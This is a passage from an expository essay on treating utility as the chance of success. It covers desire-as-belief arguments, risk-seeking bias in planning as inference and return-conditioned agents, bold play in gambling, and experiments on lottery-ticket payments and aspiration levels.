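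These problems disappear if each agent can have her own S. Target-based analysts allow this, since different people can have different targets. But then the formula doesn't count against Hume. The student values an easy paper at 0.8 because she wants to pass and believes that an easy paper gives her a 0.8 chance of passing. Someone with the same beliefs who wanted to fail would value it at 0.2. When utility is written as P(S | A), the agent's desire determines which S is used, and her beliefs determine the probability.

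Nor is P(S | A) the agent's credence in any fixed proposition, except in trivial cases. It relates two credences, P(S and A) and P(A). Suppose the probability of some proposition C, perhaps "A would lead to success", always equalled P(S | A). Learning A leaves P(S | A) unchanged, so it would also leave the probability of C unchanged. A and C would then have to remain independent whatever the agent discovered, but hints like those in the table would make them dependent. Lewis published a result of this kind in 1976, about the probability of "if" sentences.

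### Degrees of goodness and shifting standards

The original thesis faces a problem even before the agent learns anything. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* gives an example in which two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. Suppose your credence that saving Ann would be good is 0.95, so by the thesis her rescue has a desirability of 0.95. Since credences can't exceed 1, neither can the desirability of rescuing both. But most people would find rescuing both about twice as desirable as rescuing only one, and would take considerable risks to save Bob after Ann was safe. For rescuing six friends to be six times as desirable as rescuing one, the thesis would require your credence that saving any given friend would be good to be at most 1/6.

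Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this problem by letting goodness have degrees. On his view, the desirability of A is the expected goodness of the world given A:

V(A) = Σ i × P(the world is good to degree i | A).

If one rescue makes the world good to degree 0.5 and two rescues make it good to degree 1, the second rescue matters as much as the first. When the only degrees are 0 and 1, the formula becomes P(S | A). A single success event can also produce the numbers for Ann and Bob, but only if S has a probability of 0.5 when exactly one friend survives. A target-based analyst would then have to say that one rescue has an even chance of being enough, which doesn't seem to be something the people in the boat believe.

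Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept his formula, and that they disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. If he is right, neither side has reason to reject the formula, but it doesn't settle whether desire can be a belief that something is good. Given the degrees of goodness, the formula follows directly from Jeffrey's. Anti-Humeans who want more from it face a further obstacle, because *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* proves that the thesis and three other reasonable conditions can all hold only in trivial cases.

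Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but change what "good" means. In the proof, G_A stays fixed while the agent's credences change. If "A is good" means "I approve of A", its content depends on the speaker and can change with the speaker's attitudes, so the proof no longer applies. They find the same feature in some theories of right action. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might say that the right act for a person is the one with the best expected results by that person's own credences. What "right" picks out then changes with those credences.

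Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, because if we may choose a new proposition for each state of mind, we need only find one with the right probability, much as the random pointer supplied an event for any utility. Hájek and Pettit answer that established theories of ethics give independent reasons for letting the proposition shift. Their reply works best for "right", where a difference in credences often shows that someone lacks information. It works less well for "good", because if I say that A is good and you deny it, we are each reporting our own attitude, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that we can still argue usefully if we assume that our minds work alike, so that a difference in approval is a sign that one of us has made a mistake. Even so, a belief that I approve of something is a belief about my desires, and it is natural to think that the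 desire explains the belief.

### Evidence or effect

The conditional probability P(S | A) measures how strongly A indicates success, which can differ from how much A contributes to it. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, illustrates the difference. In a version where success means getting a single prize, you may take a closed box alone, or the box and a lottery ticket that has a 1% chance of winning the same prize. Yesterday, someone who predicts such choices correctly 90% of the time put the prize in the box if they expected you to leave the ticket, and left the box empty otherwise.

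If you leave the ticket, the box contains the prize with probability 0.9, so P(S | A) = 0.9. If you take the ticket as well as the box, the box contains the prize with probability 0.1, and when it doesn't, the ticket wins with probability 0.01, so P(S | A) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. Evidential decision theorists choose the act with the highest P(S | A), so they recommend leaving the ticket, and they can point out that people who leave it win far more often.

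Causal decision theorists recommend taking the ticket. Leaving it is evidence that you will succeed, but your choice can't change what is already in the box. If you think the box contains the prize with probability q, you succeed with probability q by taking the box alone and q + 0.01(1 − q) by taking both. When q is 0.5, these are 0.5 and 0.505.

Lewis was a causal decision theorist about choice, yet he used Jeffrey's evidential formula in his argument about desire. Winning a million dollars is highly desirable even for someone who can do nothing to win it, so Lewis kept the desirability of a proposition separate from the question of which act to choose. Other philosophers think the two should match. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* argues that anti-Humeans may escape Lewis's proof by adopting a version of causal decision theory. They may escape because causal value violates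 the invariance requirement. In the ticket example, taking both has a causal value of 0.505 when q = 0.5, but learning that you will take both lowers q to 0.1 and the value to 0.109. The case of Ann and Bob remains a problem for the original thesis, however, because a causal theorist would also say that saving both is about twice as good.

Planning by conditioning on success uses the evidential quantity. If you assume that you got the prize, and the two choices were equally likely beforehand, the probability that you left the ticket is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.109), or about 0.89. For the courier described earlier, the evidential and causal readings agree as long as nothing hidden affects both the choice of road and the time of arrival. But suppose the main road is clear on half of all days, and couriers learn from the radio when it is clear and take it only then. Parcels sent by the main road arrive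 on time with probability 0.9 when it is clear and 0.4 when it is busy. In the delivery records, 90% of parcels sent by the main road will have arrived on time, but a courier without a radio who always took that road would succeed with probability 0.65.

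## What happens to risk and luck

When results depend partly on chance, histories that ended well contain more good luck than histories in general. A planner that conditions on success treats this luck as normal. An example is the earlier choice between a sure return of −1 and a gamble that returns 0 with probability 0.4 and −4 with probability 0.6. The courier's problem with two forks didn't show this effect because each route had a fixed return.

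### The exponential recipe as a target

For one particular target, the two recipes for turning value into probability give the same numbers. Let 0 be the best possible return, and suppose that the target T lies below it by a random amount D. Let D have an exponential distribution with mean α, so that the chance of D being at least d is exp(−d/α). A return x then meets the target when D is at least −x, so

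P(T ≤ x) = P(D ≥ −x) = exp(x/α).

In control as inference, this is the probability of the optimality event. An exponentiated return is therefore the chance of meeting a target that lies, on average, α below the best possible return. If the return X is uncertain and independent of the target T, the chance of meeting it is E[exp(X/α)].

The density of this target rises towards the best return, so the agent seeks risk. Bordley and colleagues' exponential target has the mirror-image density, which falls as outcomes improve from the worst, so it produces risk aversion.

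The table applies the recipe to the sure return and the gamble. The last column gives the gamble's posterior probability when both options have equal prior probability.

| α | P(O = 1), sure return | P(O = 1), gamble | Posterior on the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.400 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.411 | 53% |
| 2.6 | 0.681 | 0.529 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.802 | 47% |

Lowering the temperature brought the courier closer to the highest return. Here, lowering it moves the target closer to 0, so the agent prefers the option most likely to give a perfect result. Raising the temperature flattens the density and makes the agent less risk-seeking, but also makes its choices more random. No temperature gives the sure return a posterior probability above about 56%, even though its expected return is 1.4 higher.

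Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, reach a similar conclusion without mentioning targets. They prove that the exact posterior is a risk-seeking limiting case of risk-sensitive control, in which a planner optimises the average of an exponentiated cost.

### How conditioning changes the odds

If the agent takes the gamble and assumes success at α = 1, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.4/0.411, or about 0.97, that the gamble paid off. Conditioning on success therefore changes the odds of the gamble as well as the choice of action.

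The backward messages show how this affects longer plans. When an action can lead to several next states, its message is its own factor exp(r/α) times the average message of those states. Taking logarithms and multiplying by α gives the rule in Levine's tutorial:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α ln E[exp(V(s′)/α)].

If only one next state is possible, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, which leaves the earlier rule Q = r + V(s′). If several are possible, the best ones dominate the average. At α = 1, the gamble has a value of ln 0.411, or −0.89, so it beats the sure return of −1 even though its expected return is −2.4.

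Very bad outcomes barely affect the value this rule gives a gamble, because their exponentials are close to 0. If the gamble's bad outcome were −400 instead of −4, its expected return would be −240, but its value would fall only from −0.89 to −0.92. The agent would still prefer the gamble to losing 1 for certain.

Levine explains that the agent plans as if it could change the odds, subject to a penalty of α times the KL divergence of the imagined odds from the real ones. With an imagined 0.97 chance of winning, the gamble's expected return would be −0.11, and the divergence is 0.78. Subtracting the divergence from the return gives −0.89 again, and no other imagined odds give a higher total. A real agent can't change the odds, so its plan assumes an influence it doesn't have.

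### Keeping the real odds

Levine's repair is to let the agent adjust its policy but not the odds. The earlier derivation looked for the policy whose histories had the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. If those histories must follow the real odds, the terms for the odds cancel, and the agent again maximises expected return plus α times the entropy of its actions. The rule becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)].

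The gamble is now worth −2.4. The agent takes the sure return with probability 0.80 at α = 1 and above 0.99 at α = 0.25, so a lower temperature again brings it closer to the best expected return.

The drawback is that the agent no longer simply conditions on success. In this example the exact posterior is easy to compute but favors the wrong option, and the agent does better with an approximation that must keep the real odds. At α = 1 the repaired policy still has a KL divergence of 0.53 from the posterior, which the agent could reduce only by assuming better odds than the real ones. Levine finds this departure from ordinary probabilistic models a little unsatisfying, though it solves the practical problem.

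Changing the restriction or the measure of divergence changes the attitude to risk. Ito and Kashima keep the real odds but replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable parameter, η. Their agent approximately minimises expected cost plus η/2 times the variance of cost. Cost here is negative reward with a term for the randomness of the policy. The table shows the effect at α = 1.

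| Setting | Value of the gamble | Probability of taking the sure return |
|---|---|---|
| η close to −1 (exact conditioning) | −0.89 | 47% |
| η close to 0 (Levine's repair) | −2.40 | 80% |
| η = 1 (risk averse) | −3.50 | 92% |

When each action has only one possible result, every value of η gives the same policy, which is why risk didn't come up in the courier's problem. If results are uncertain, someone has to choose η, and planning as inference gives no reason to prefer one value.

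*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different calculations. One finds the single most probable combination of actions and outcomes. At α = 1, that combination is taking the gamble and winning, which has a weight of 0.4, compared with 0.368 for the sure return. Another fixes a sequence of actions in advance and averages over outcomes, so the plan can't respond to events.

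Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' own version searches for the policy with the highest average exponentiated return, and lets each action depend on what has happened so far. It is also risk-seeking, but as α rises it approaches the ordinary goal of maximising expected reward. It picks the best policy instead of sampling from a posterior, so it doesn't become random as α rises. They found that the older calculations are adequate only when chance has little influence on results, and supported this with tests on artificial problems and on tasks from an international planning competition.

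### Averaging before exponentiating

Tolpin's posterior over whole policies avoids the false odds by averaging each policy's return over luck before exponentiating it. The optimality variable exponentiates each possible return first and then averages over luck. With Tolpin's order, the gamble gets a weight of exp(−2.4) and the sure return a weight of exp(−1), so at α = 1 the sure return has a probability of 0.80, as in Levine's repair.

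K-learning, by contrast, exponentiates first by design. Its optimism is worthwhile when trying an action teaches the agent something, but not when the result depends only on luck.

The policy posterior and Levine's repair differ when an agent can return to the same choice. In one of Tolpin's examples, the agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait, which earns no reward. After waiting, it faces the same choice again with probability 1/2, and otherwise the task ends. At α = 1, the agent takes the reward with probability 0.73 under the policy posterior and 0.55 with an entropy bonus, because each return to the choice is another chance to earn the bonus.

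Computing a posterior over policies usually requires an approximation, which can let luck affect the result again. Tolpin's algorithm simulates several copies of the agent and gives more weight to copies that collect more reward. A copy might do well because it was lucky, so the algorithm gives two copies the same result if they take the same action in the same state on the same visit.

In a small slippery grid, the agent starts beside a swamp that carries a 5-point penalty, and the shortest path to the goal risks slipping into it. The policy mostly moved away from the swamp first when the copies shared their luck, but often took the short path when each copy had its own.

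Tolpin compared the method with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that maximises reward plus entropy, on three larger problems:

- In blackjack, the policy posterior lost 0.19 per game on average and soft actor-critic lost 0.32. The best possible policy loses 0.06. Soft actor-critic came closer to this, with a loss of 0.08, when Tolpin reduced its entropy bonus to a hundredth. Multiplying the rewards by 100 brought the policy posterior's loss down to 0.12.
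- In Triangle Tireworld, a driver may get a flat tyre on any road, and only some places have spares. On one map the policy posterior reached the goal 29% of the time, against 43% for soft actor-critic. Dividing all rewards by five raised its success rate to 44%.
- In Academic Advising, a student chooses courses and may fail them. Average returns were fairly close on two of the three curricula. On the other, the policy posterior averaged −65 and soft actor-critic −49, and the worst 5% of runs averaged −176 and −97.

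The Tireworld result is odd because larger rewards should help by concentrating the posterior on policies with higher expected returns. The approximation is the more likely cause. The experiments show that the method can handle random outcomes without optimality variables. They wouldn't support a claim that it is a better way to collect reward, and Tolpin doesn't make one. The method is also risk-neutral, so it doesn't penalize the very bad runs in Academic Advising beyond their effect on expected return.

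### Agents that imitate successful histories

Luck can mislead agents that have no optimality variable. The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is trained on recorded histories to predict an agent's next action from its situation and the return it later collected. The user then asks for a high return, and the system takes the actions it predicts would accompany one. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a much simpler network trained in the same way does about as well on most of a standard set of movement tasks. This suggests conditioning on the return matters more than the type of network.

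Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, used a choice among three actions to show how the method fails. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but loses enough the rest of the time to average −2.5. The third also loses on average and never gives exactly 1. If the recorded agent chose at random, two thirds of the histories with a reward of 1 come from the first action and one third from the second. An agent conditioned on a reward of 1 copies these proportions and earns −0.17 on average, and more data only makes it copy them more precisely.

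They also proved when such an agent can reliably get what it asks for. Learning that a history reached the goal must not change the odds of what happened after each action. The earlier gamble fails this condition because the probability shifts from 0.4 to 0.97. Many standard tests came close to meeting it because their outcomes were nearly predictable, so the problem was hard to see in them.

Their remedy, ESPER, sorts histories into groups and labels each history with its group's average return. One network learns to predict from a history's group what the environment will do next, while the sorting network learns to form groups that are useless for this. The groups must still help to predict the agent's actions, so they end up describing behaviour rather than luck. Asking for a high average return then leads to good behaviour. Like Tolpin's method, ESPER averages over luck before conditioning.

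ESPER earned the maximum of 1 in the gambling problem, where the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81% of games and the Decision Transformer won 57%. Training the Decision Transformer on all five million frames instead of 5% of them did not help. But ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to settings.

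*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) develops the same principle by conditioning only on what the agent controls. The method guarantees that the agent achieves the requested return, and it outperformed ordinary return conditioning when outcomes were highly random. It still has trouble combining the good parts of different mediocre histories.

### When imitating success is safe

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that imitating successful histories never lowers the success rate, even when luck helped to produce them. Suppose an agent faces a single choice, Q is the chance of success after each action, and V is the average of Q under the old policy. Conditioning on success multiplies each action's probability by Q/V. The new success rate is E[Q²]/V, which exceeds V by the variance of Q divided by V. The success rate can't fall because a variance can't be negative.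 Russo extends the result to long sequences of actions, where copying the actions in a lucky history doesn't reproduce the luck.

The improvement may be tiny. If two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505 and the agent starts by choosing at random, one round of conditioning raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. That increase is 1% of the possible gain. This failure is at least easy to notice, because the policy hardly changes.

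Russo's theorem is compatible with Paster and colleagues' example, where conditioning on a reward of 1 raises the chance of getting it from 0.5 to 0.83. But this success event doesn't depend on the size of the losses, which the user presumably cares about.

Russo therefore suggests a success event that preserves expected return. If returns run from 0 to 1, a history with return y counts as a success with probability y. The chance of success then equals the expected return. This is equivalent to having a target with a flat density, which makes an agent neutral about risk.

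With this labelling, the sure return and the gamble have their earlier success probabilities of 0.75 and 0.4. After one round of conditioning, the agent chooses the sure return with probability 0.65. A second round raises this to 0.78, and further rounds bring it as close to 1 as we like. The agent still infers that a successful gamble must have paid off, but this no longer distorts its choice. In a single choice like this one, the bias towards the gamble comes from the rising density of the exponential target. Avoiding that bias means giving up the exponential's convenient property of turning sums of rewards into products.

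Developers often count a history as successful if its return exceeds a threshold. Russo tested this with 100 options whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. One is steady, with an average of 0.9, and the others average 0.5 but often give payoffs close to 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the steady option succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so conditioning strongly favours the right choice. At 0.99, the steady option succeeds about 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one about 6%. Moderately high thresholds therefore improved the average payoff faster than the flat target did, while very high ones made it worse.

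### Gambling to reach a fixed target

An agent with accurate beliefs may also gamble if it has a fixed target that it probably can't reach safely. In a well-known textbook problem, a gambler wants to turn a small sum into 100 units by betting on a coin. Each bet wins or loses the amount staked. Suppose the gambler has 25 units and a 0.4 chance of winning each bet.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that the best strategy in such an unfavourable game is "bold play", which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. Schweinsberg (2005) recounts this result in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*. In this game the gambler must win a bet of 25 and then a bet of 50, so the chance of success is 0.4², or 0.16. Betting one unit at a time succeeds about six times in 100 trillion.

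*The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the reason. The gambler ends with either 100 or nothing, so the chance of success is the expected final sum divided by 100. Each bet loses a fifth of its stake on average, so the gambler should stake as little as possible in total. Bold play stakes 25 units and then, with probability 0.4, another 50, for an expected total of 45. The expected loss is 9, which leaves 16 of the original 25, or a 16% chance of success. Someone who bets one unit at a time makes so many bets that the expected loss is almost the whole 25.

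This gambler knows that bold play fails 84% of the time. But a step utility at 100 gives 25 units the same value as nothing, so the gambler loses no utility if the play fails. If money were useful in any amount, the gambler would do better to keep the 25 units.

The same target can also make the gambler cautious. When each bet has a 0.6 chance of winning, the best strategy is to bet one unit at a time, which reaches 100 more than 99.99% of the time. Bold play would succeed only 36% of the time, because a single early loss could end the game before the gambler benefited from the favorable odds.

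## Whether people treat the chance of success as utility

The gambler who wants 100 units and nothing else is hypothetical. Economists have tested whether real people maximise their chance of success by rewarding them with chances to win a single prize, and by looking for sudden changes in their choices around a sum they hope to reach.

### Paying people in lottery tickets

Many economic experiments need participants who are neutral about risk, but most people avoid risk even when the stakes are small. To address this, C. A. Smith proposed in 1961 that participants earn lottery tickets instead of money, with each ticket adding one percentage point to their chance of winning a fixed prize. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf first used this method in 1979. Winning the prize is the success event, so someone with n tickets has an expected utility of n/100, the chance of winning.

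This person may be very cautious about money in general, but only two amounts are possible here, so the shape of the utility curve between them doesn't matter. An option that yields an uncertain number of tickets is worth the same as getting its average number for certain. Anyone who maximises expected utility should therefore be risk neutral in tickets.

The binary lottery procedure uses a real random draw where the equivalence theorem uses an imaginary one. In *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Oechssler and Sofianos, 2019), participants rolled two ten-sided dice for a number from 1 to 100 and won 5 euros if it was no higher than their number of tickets. The roll is an uncertain target with a flat density. Experimenters can also choose other densities. *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences* (Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut, 2008)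 describes a laboratory currency in which f units, up to a maximum of 2, give a chance of (f/2)² of winning the prize. This gives the target a rising density, so participants should seek risk.

These predictions need only two of the axioms described earlier. Monotonicity means that people prefer a larger chance of the prize. Decomposability, which experimenters call the reduction of compound lotteries, means that people treat a lottery over lotteries as one lottery with the same final chances. For example, they must treat a coin flip between 72 tickets and 16 tickets as a 44% chance of the prize. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, point out that the predictions hold even if people break the other axioms. Someone who exaggerates small probabilities will still prefer a 44% chance to a 40% chance if they combine the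 two stages first.

### What the ticket experiments found

In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* (1995, journal version 1999), Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink had participants choose between lotteries and value them, paying one group in tickets and another in money. The ticket group departed significantly further from risk neutrality. The gap grew when participants could easily see the average and spread of each option's payoffs, so difficulty with the arithmetic is an unlikely explanation. After this result, most experimenters stopped paying participants in tickets.

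Oechssler and Sofianos tested it again with 119 people in Heidelberg. One task offered four options, each settled by a coin flip.

| Option | Chance of the prize | Tickets on heads | Tickets on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 40% | 52 | 28 |
| 3 | 44% | 72 | 16 |
| 4 | 42% | 84 | 0 |

Everyone should have picked option 3, but only 34% did. Another 58% picked option 1 or 2, giving up some chance of the prize for a steadier number of tickets. People would choose this way if they treated tickets like money. Someone who valued tickets by their square root, for example, would narrowly prefer option 2.

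The other task was a list of ten choices between a steady option and a more variable one that improved from row to row. Only 17% of people made the risk-neutral choice, switching to the variable option at the row where it began to offer more tickets on average, and 74% switched later. In both tasks together, 11 of 110 people made the risk-neutral choice each time. In earlier studies at the same laboratory, which paid money for the list of choices, 15% to 26% of participants made the risk-neutral choice, so using tickets instead of money seemed to make no difference.

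The published version of this work, *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos, 2021), likewise reports that fewer than half of participants behaved as if risk neutral. A statistical model of their choices gave modest evidence of a slight shift towards neutrality.

Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (2013). They used simple choices between lotteries, so the results did not depend on how participants expected other people to behave. Participants were generally risk averse when the lotteries paid money, and shifted significantly towards risk neutrality when the lotteries paid tickets. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* extends the result to reports of beliefs. A common payment rule gives risk-averse people an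 incentive to move their reports towards 50%, because this evens out their earnings. In one of the paper's calculations, a moderately risk-averse person who believes an event has a 30% chance would report 34%. In theory, paying in tickets removes this incentive, and participants' reports moved in the predicted direction.

A later study of beliefs is less informative. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues' *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries* (2014) asked 126 students to spread their bets over the possible proportions of red balls in a cage. Average answers under ticket and money payments differed by only about two percentage points. The theory predicts almost no difference in this task, but the same result would be expected if tickets had no effect on anyone.

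### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. People can shift towards risk neutrality while most of them remain risk averse, so the 2013 and 2021 results differ more on the size of the effect than on whether it exists. Selten and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with either, because in their experiment tickets moved people further from risk neutrality.

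Whether people treat a compound lottery like the equivalent single lottery may depend on how many stages it has. In *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* (2012), Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout tested this reduction assumption. One of their two-stage lotteries began with a coin flip between $10 and $20, and anyone who got $10 then played double or nothing. The equivalent single lottery pays $20 with probability 3/4. People who made just one choice, knowing it would count, showed no significant preference between such pairs. People who made 40 choices violated the assumption. For them, the experimenters picked one choice at random for payment, which added another stage.

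The Heidelberg list of choices had four layers of chance: a coin flip determined the task, a die roll the row, another roll the tickets, and a final roll the prize. These layers could have made it harder for participants to see tickets as a simple chance of winning. But they can't be the whole explanation, since the 2013 study also found a shift when participants made several choices and only one counted. The evidence that people reduce lotteries correctly when they make a single choice is also limited, because only 32 people compared a two-stage lottery with its exact equivalent, and they were spread over ten such pairs.

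Experience with money may matter too. Berg and colleagues reviewed auctions in which four people bid for an item and the highest bidder pays their own bid. In equilibrium, risk-neutral bidders offer three quarters of what the item is worth to them, and risk-averse bidders offer more. With money payments, the excess over the risk-neutral bid grew by about 0.11 for each extra unit of value. It grew just as fast when people who had already bid for money switched to tickets. For people new to these auctions, tickets halved the figure to 0.05, and it fell below 0.01 when they returned for a second round. Habits learned with money therefore seem to persist, but this interpretation assumes that bidders play the equilibrium, and Harrison and colleagues criticise many tests of the method for relying on such assumptions.

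Weak incentives could also explain some mistakes. In the Heidelberg list, switching one row too late cost 3.5 tickets, worth about 17 cents. Since that row had only a 1 in 20 chance of counting, the expected loss was less than a cent. But careless mistakes should go in both directions, and eight times as many people switched too late as too early.

Oechssler and Sofianos cite an experiment by Niemeyer, Reiss and Sadrieh that paid people the average result of many draws from the lottery they chose. Most behaved as if risk neutral, perhaps because averages are easier to follow when the payment is itself an average. But *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* reports that ticket payments can induce preferences chosen by the experimenter in the same kind of ten-row list that Oechssler and Sofianos used. The method evidently works in some settings, but nobody can yet say reliably which ones.

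### Jumps at an aspiration level

Tickets impose a success event on people. Other researchers have asked whether people bring one with them, in the form of an aspiration level, a sum that they particularly want to reach. Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, built a model in which people care about the overall chances of success and failure as well as about the amounts. Since the chance of failure is one minus the chance of success, we can write the value of an option as

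E[u(X)] + k P(X ≥ a),

where u is an ordinary utility function, a is the aspiration level and k is the extra weight on reaching it. The chance of reaching a is the average of a step that rises from 0 to 1 at a. The rule is therefore the same as maximising expected utility with a function that jumps by k at the aspiration.

Let u(x) be x/100, let the aspiration be 50, and let k, the jump in utility at the aspiration, be 0.5. A sure 45 is worth 0.45, while a coin flip between 20 and 60 is worth 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65, so the person takes the flip even though its average is lower. A sure 55 is worth 1.05, which beats the 0.85 of a coin flip between 20 and 100, even though the flip has a higher average. The jump makes people take risks when they would otherwise fall short of their aspiration, and avoid risks when they have reached it.

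In terms of targets, this person thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the target is exactly 50 and a 2/3 chance that it lies anywhere between 0 and 100. A jump in utility therefore corresponds to a lump of probability on one target. Finding such a jump would suggest that people have a specific threshold in mind, though it would not refute expected utility.

In *Risk Preference and Aspiration Level*, Lopes and Schneider had 89 people rank six lotteries under different payment rules. In one condition, everyone whose preferred lotteries won an average of at least $80 received $2. In another, only the two people with the largest winnings received a prize. Slightly more than half of the participants responded strongly, becoming more cautious under the low $80 threshold and taking more risks in the contest. This shows that many people can adjust to a threshold, but not that they have thresholds of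 their own, because the payment rule made the threshold matter.

In *Aspirations as reference points*, 172 people stated a personal aspiration and then made six risky choices in a row. The aspiration was their main reference point in the early choices, and their starting wealth replaced it later. Asking people to name a goal may have made them think about it more.

Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, tested the common assumption that people aspire to avoid a loss, which would make utility jump at zero. Turning a tiny loss into a tiny gain should then matter much more than an equally small change elsewhere. They found no sign of this in two experiments, with either simple or complex lotteries. Choices overall were consistent with prospect theory, the leading descriptive theory of risky choice, whose utility function has a kink at zero but no jump.

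They add that people with different aspiration levels could also have produced the results. If each person's utility jumps at their own aspiration level, the group's average utility rises gradually, and its height at x depends on how many people would be satisfied with x. The group then looks like one person with an uncertain target, although every member knows their own target exactly. Researchers therefore can't tell from pooled data whether people have different known targets or are uncertain about their targets.

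Evidence from outside the laboratory is indirect. *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success, and Stock Returns* reports that stocks with a high probability of reaching an aspiration level have lower expected returns, even after controlling for common risk factors. Investors may be paying extra for a good chance of success, but we can't tell from stock prices what any investor was aiming for.

In the theoretical paper *Attitudes Toward Success and Failure*, Alaoui and Penta (2026) distinguish four ways in which attitudes to risk can reverse around a threshold. For example, a salesperson may gamble rather than settle for a result just below the cutoff for a bonus. The paper shows that bends and kinks in a utility function can produce these reversals, so observing one does not by itself establish that utility jumps at the threshold.

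### Prospect theory in the language of targets

Prospect theory, published by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. According to the theory, each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, losses matter more than equal gains, and people treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are.

LiCalzi derives the first three features from beliefs about a target. The reference point is the most likely target, and targets are less likely the farther they are from it, which makes utility S-shaped. Losses matter more than gains because targets just below the reference point are more likely than targets just above it. If the target has a 30% chance of lying within 10 units below the reference point and a 15% chance of lying within 10 units above it, a loss of 10 lowers utility twice as much as a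 gain of 10 raises it.

LiCalzi replaces the distorted probabilities with a target that depends on the options offered. His main example is a version of the Allais paradox, which Maurice Allais devised to challenge expected utility. The table shows the choices Kahneman and Tversky reported. The last column adds the chance of success if the agent's target is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2,500.

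| Option | Payoffs | Chosen by | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 (33%), 2,400 (66%), 0 (1%) | 18% | 0.9636 |
| B | 2,400 for certain | 82% | 0.9600 |
| C | 2,500 (33%), otherwise 0 | 83% | 0.3300 |
| D | 2,400 (34%), otherwise 0 | 17% | 0.3264 |

A and B both include a 66% chance of 2,400. Replacing it with a 66% chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D. With any fixed utility function, someone who prefers B to A must also prefer D to C, but most people choose B over A and C over D.

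In prospect theory, people choose B because they exaggerate the 1% chance of getting nothing from A. In LiCalzi's explanation, someone offered 2,400 for certain starts to treat 2,400 as the target. If the new target is exactly 2,400 with probability 0.3 and otherwise follows the old distribution, A succeeds with probability 0.9715 and B with probability 0.9720. B is the better choice whenever the probability of the 2,400 target is above about 0.27. If the target in the second problem were drawn from D's payoffs with the same probability, C would still be the better choice, as long as that probability was below about 0.51.

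The explanation is simple, but LiCalzi has to adjust it for other puzzles. Most people prefer a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000. To explain this, he supposes that the option with the larger prize influences the target more than twice as strongly as the other. When all the outcomes are losses, he also changes the rule so that exactly meeting the target counts as a failure. Each adjustment is plausible by itself, but a theory is hard to refute when its weights are set after the choices are known.

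Experiments have examined one prediction of the account, that people become more cautious when a sure amount is available. *Avoiding Risk in the Lab* cites several findings that fit, including that Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe found lower risk aversion when they measured it without any sure prize. Prospect theory and other explanations of why people favour safe options predict much the same, so these findings are weak support for targets in particular.

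A closer test uses gambles as reference points. Suppose the original target is uniform between 0 and 10 and the option serving as the reference point gets a weight of 0.3. If the target shifts towards a sure 5, a gamble on 10 or nothing needs a 65% chance of winning to be as attractive as the sure 5. If the target shifts towards an even gamble on 10 or nothing, a sure amount must reach about 6.1 to match that gamble. People should therefore like gambles more when a gamble is their reference point. Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, found this effect in two experiments, both between groups and within the same people. Participants were virtually risk neutral when they compared a fixed gamble with varying sure amounts. Sprenger was testing theories in which expectations set the reference point, and the result supports those theories as much as LiCalzi's.

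LiCalzi also suggested that some experiments find no risk seeking over losses because they ignore differences between people's targets, and he hoped that someone would test this. A good test would ask each person how likely various targets are and use the answers to predict that person's choices. None of the experiments described here did this. *Aspirations as reference points* came closest, but it asked for a single aspiration instead of a distribution.

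### Whether targets come more naturally

The ticket experiments count against LiCalzi's argument that targets are easier to use than utilities. Participants in Heidelberg had an explicit target and knew its distribution. They could maximise their chance of meeting it by choosing the option with the highest average number of tickets, yet most did not. A defender of targets could fairly reply that nobody cares about the roll of two dice in the way that a retirement saver cares about the cost of living, but this attributes the appeal of targets to familiar goals, not to the ease of reasoning about probabilities. An analyst may still learn a lot by asking clients how much would be enough, but shouldn't assume that clients left to themselves would choose the option most likely to provide it.

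## Training language models to maximise the chance of a correct answer

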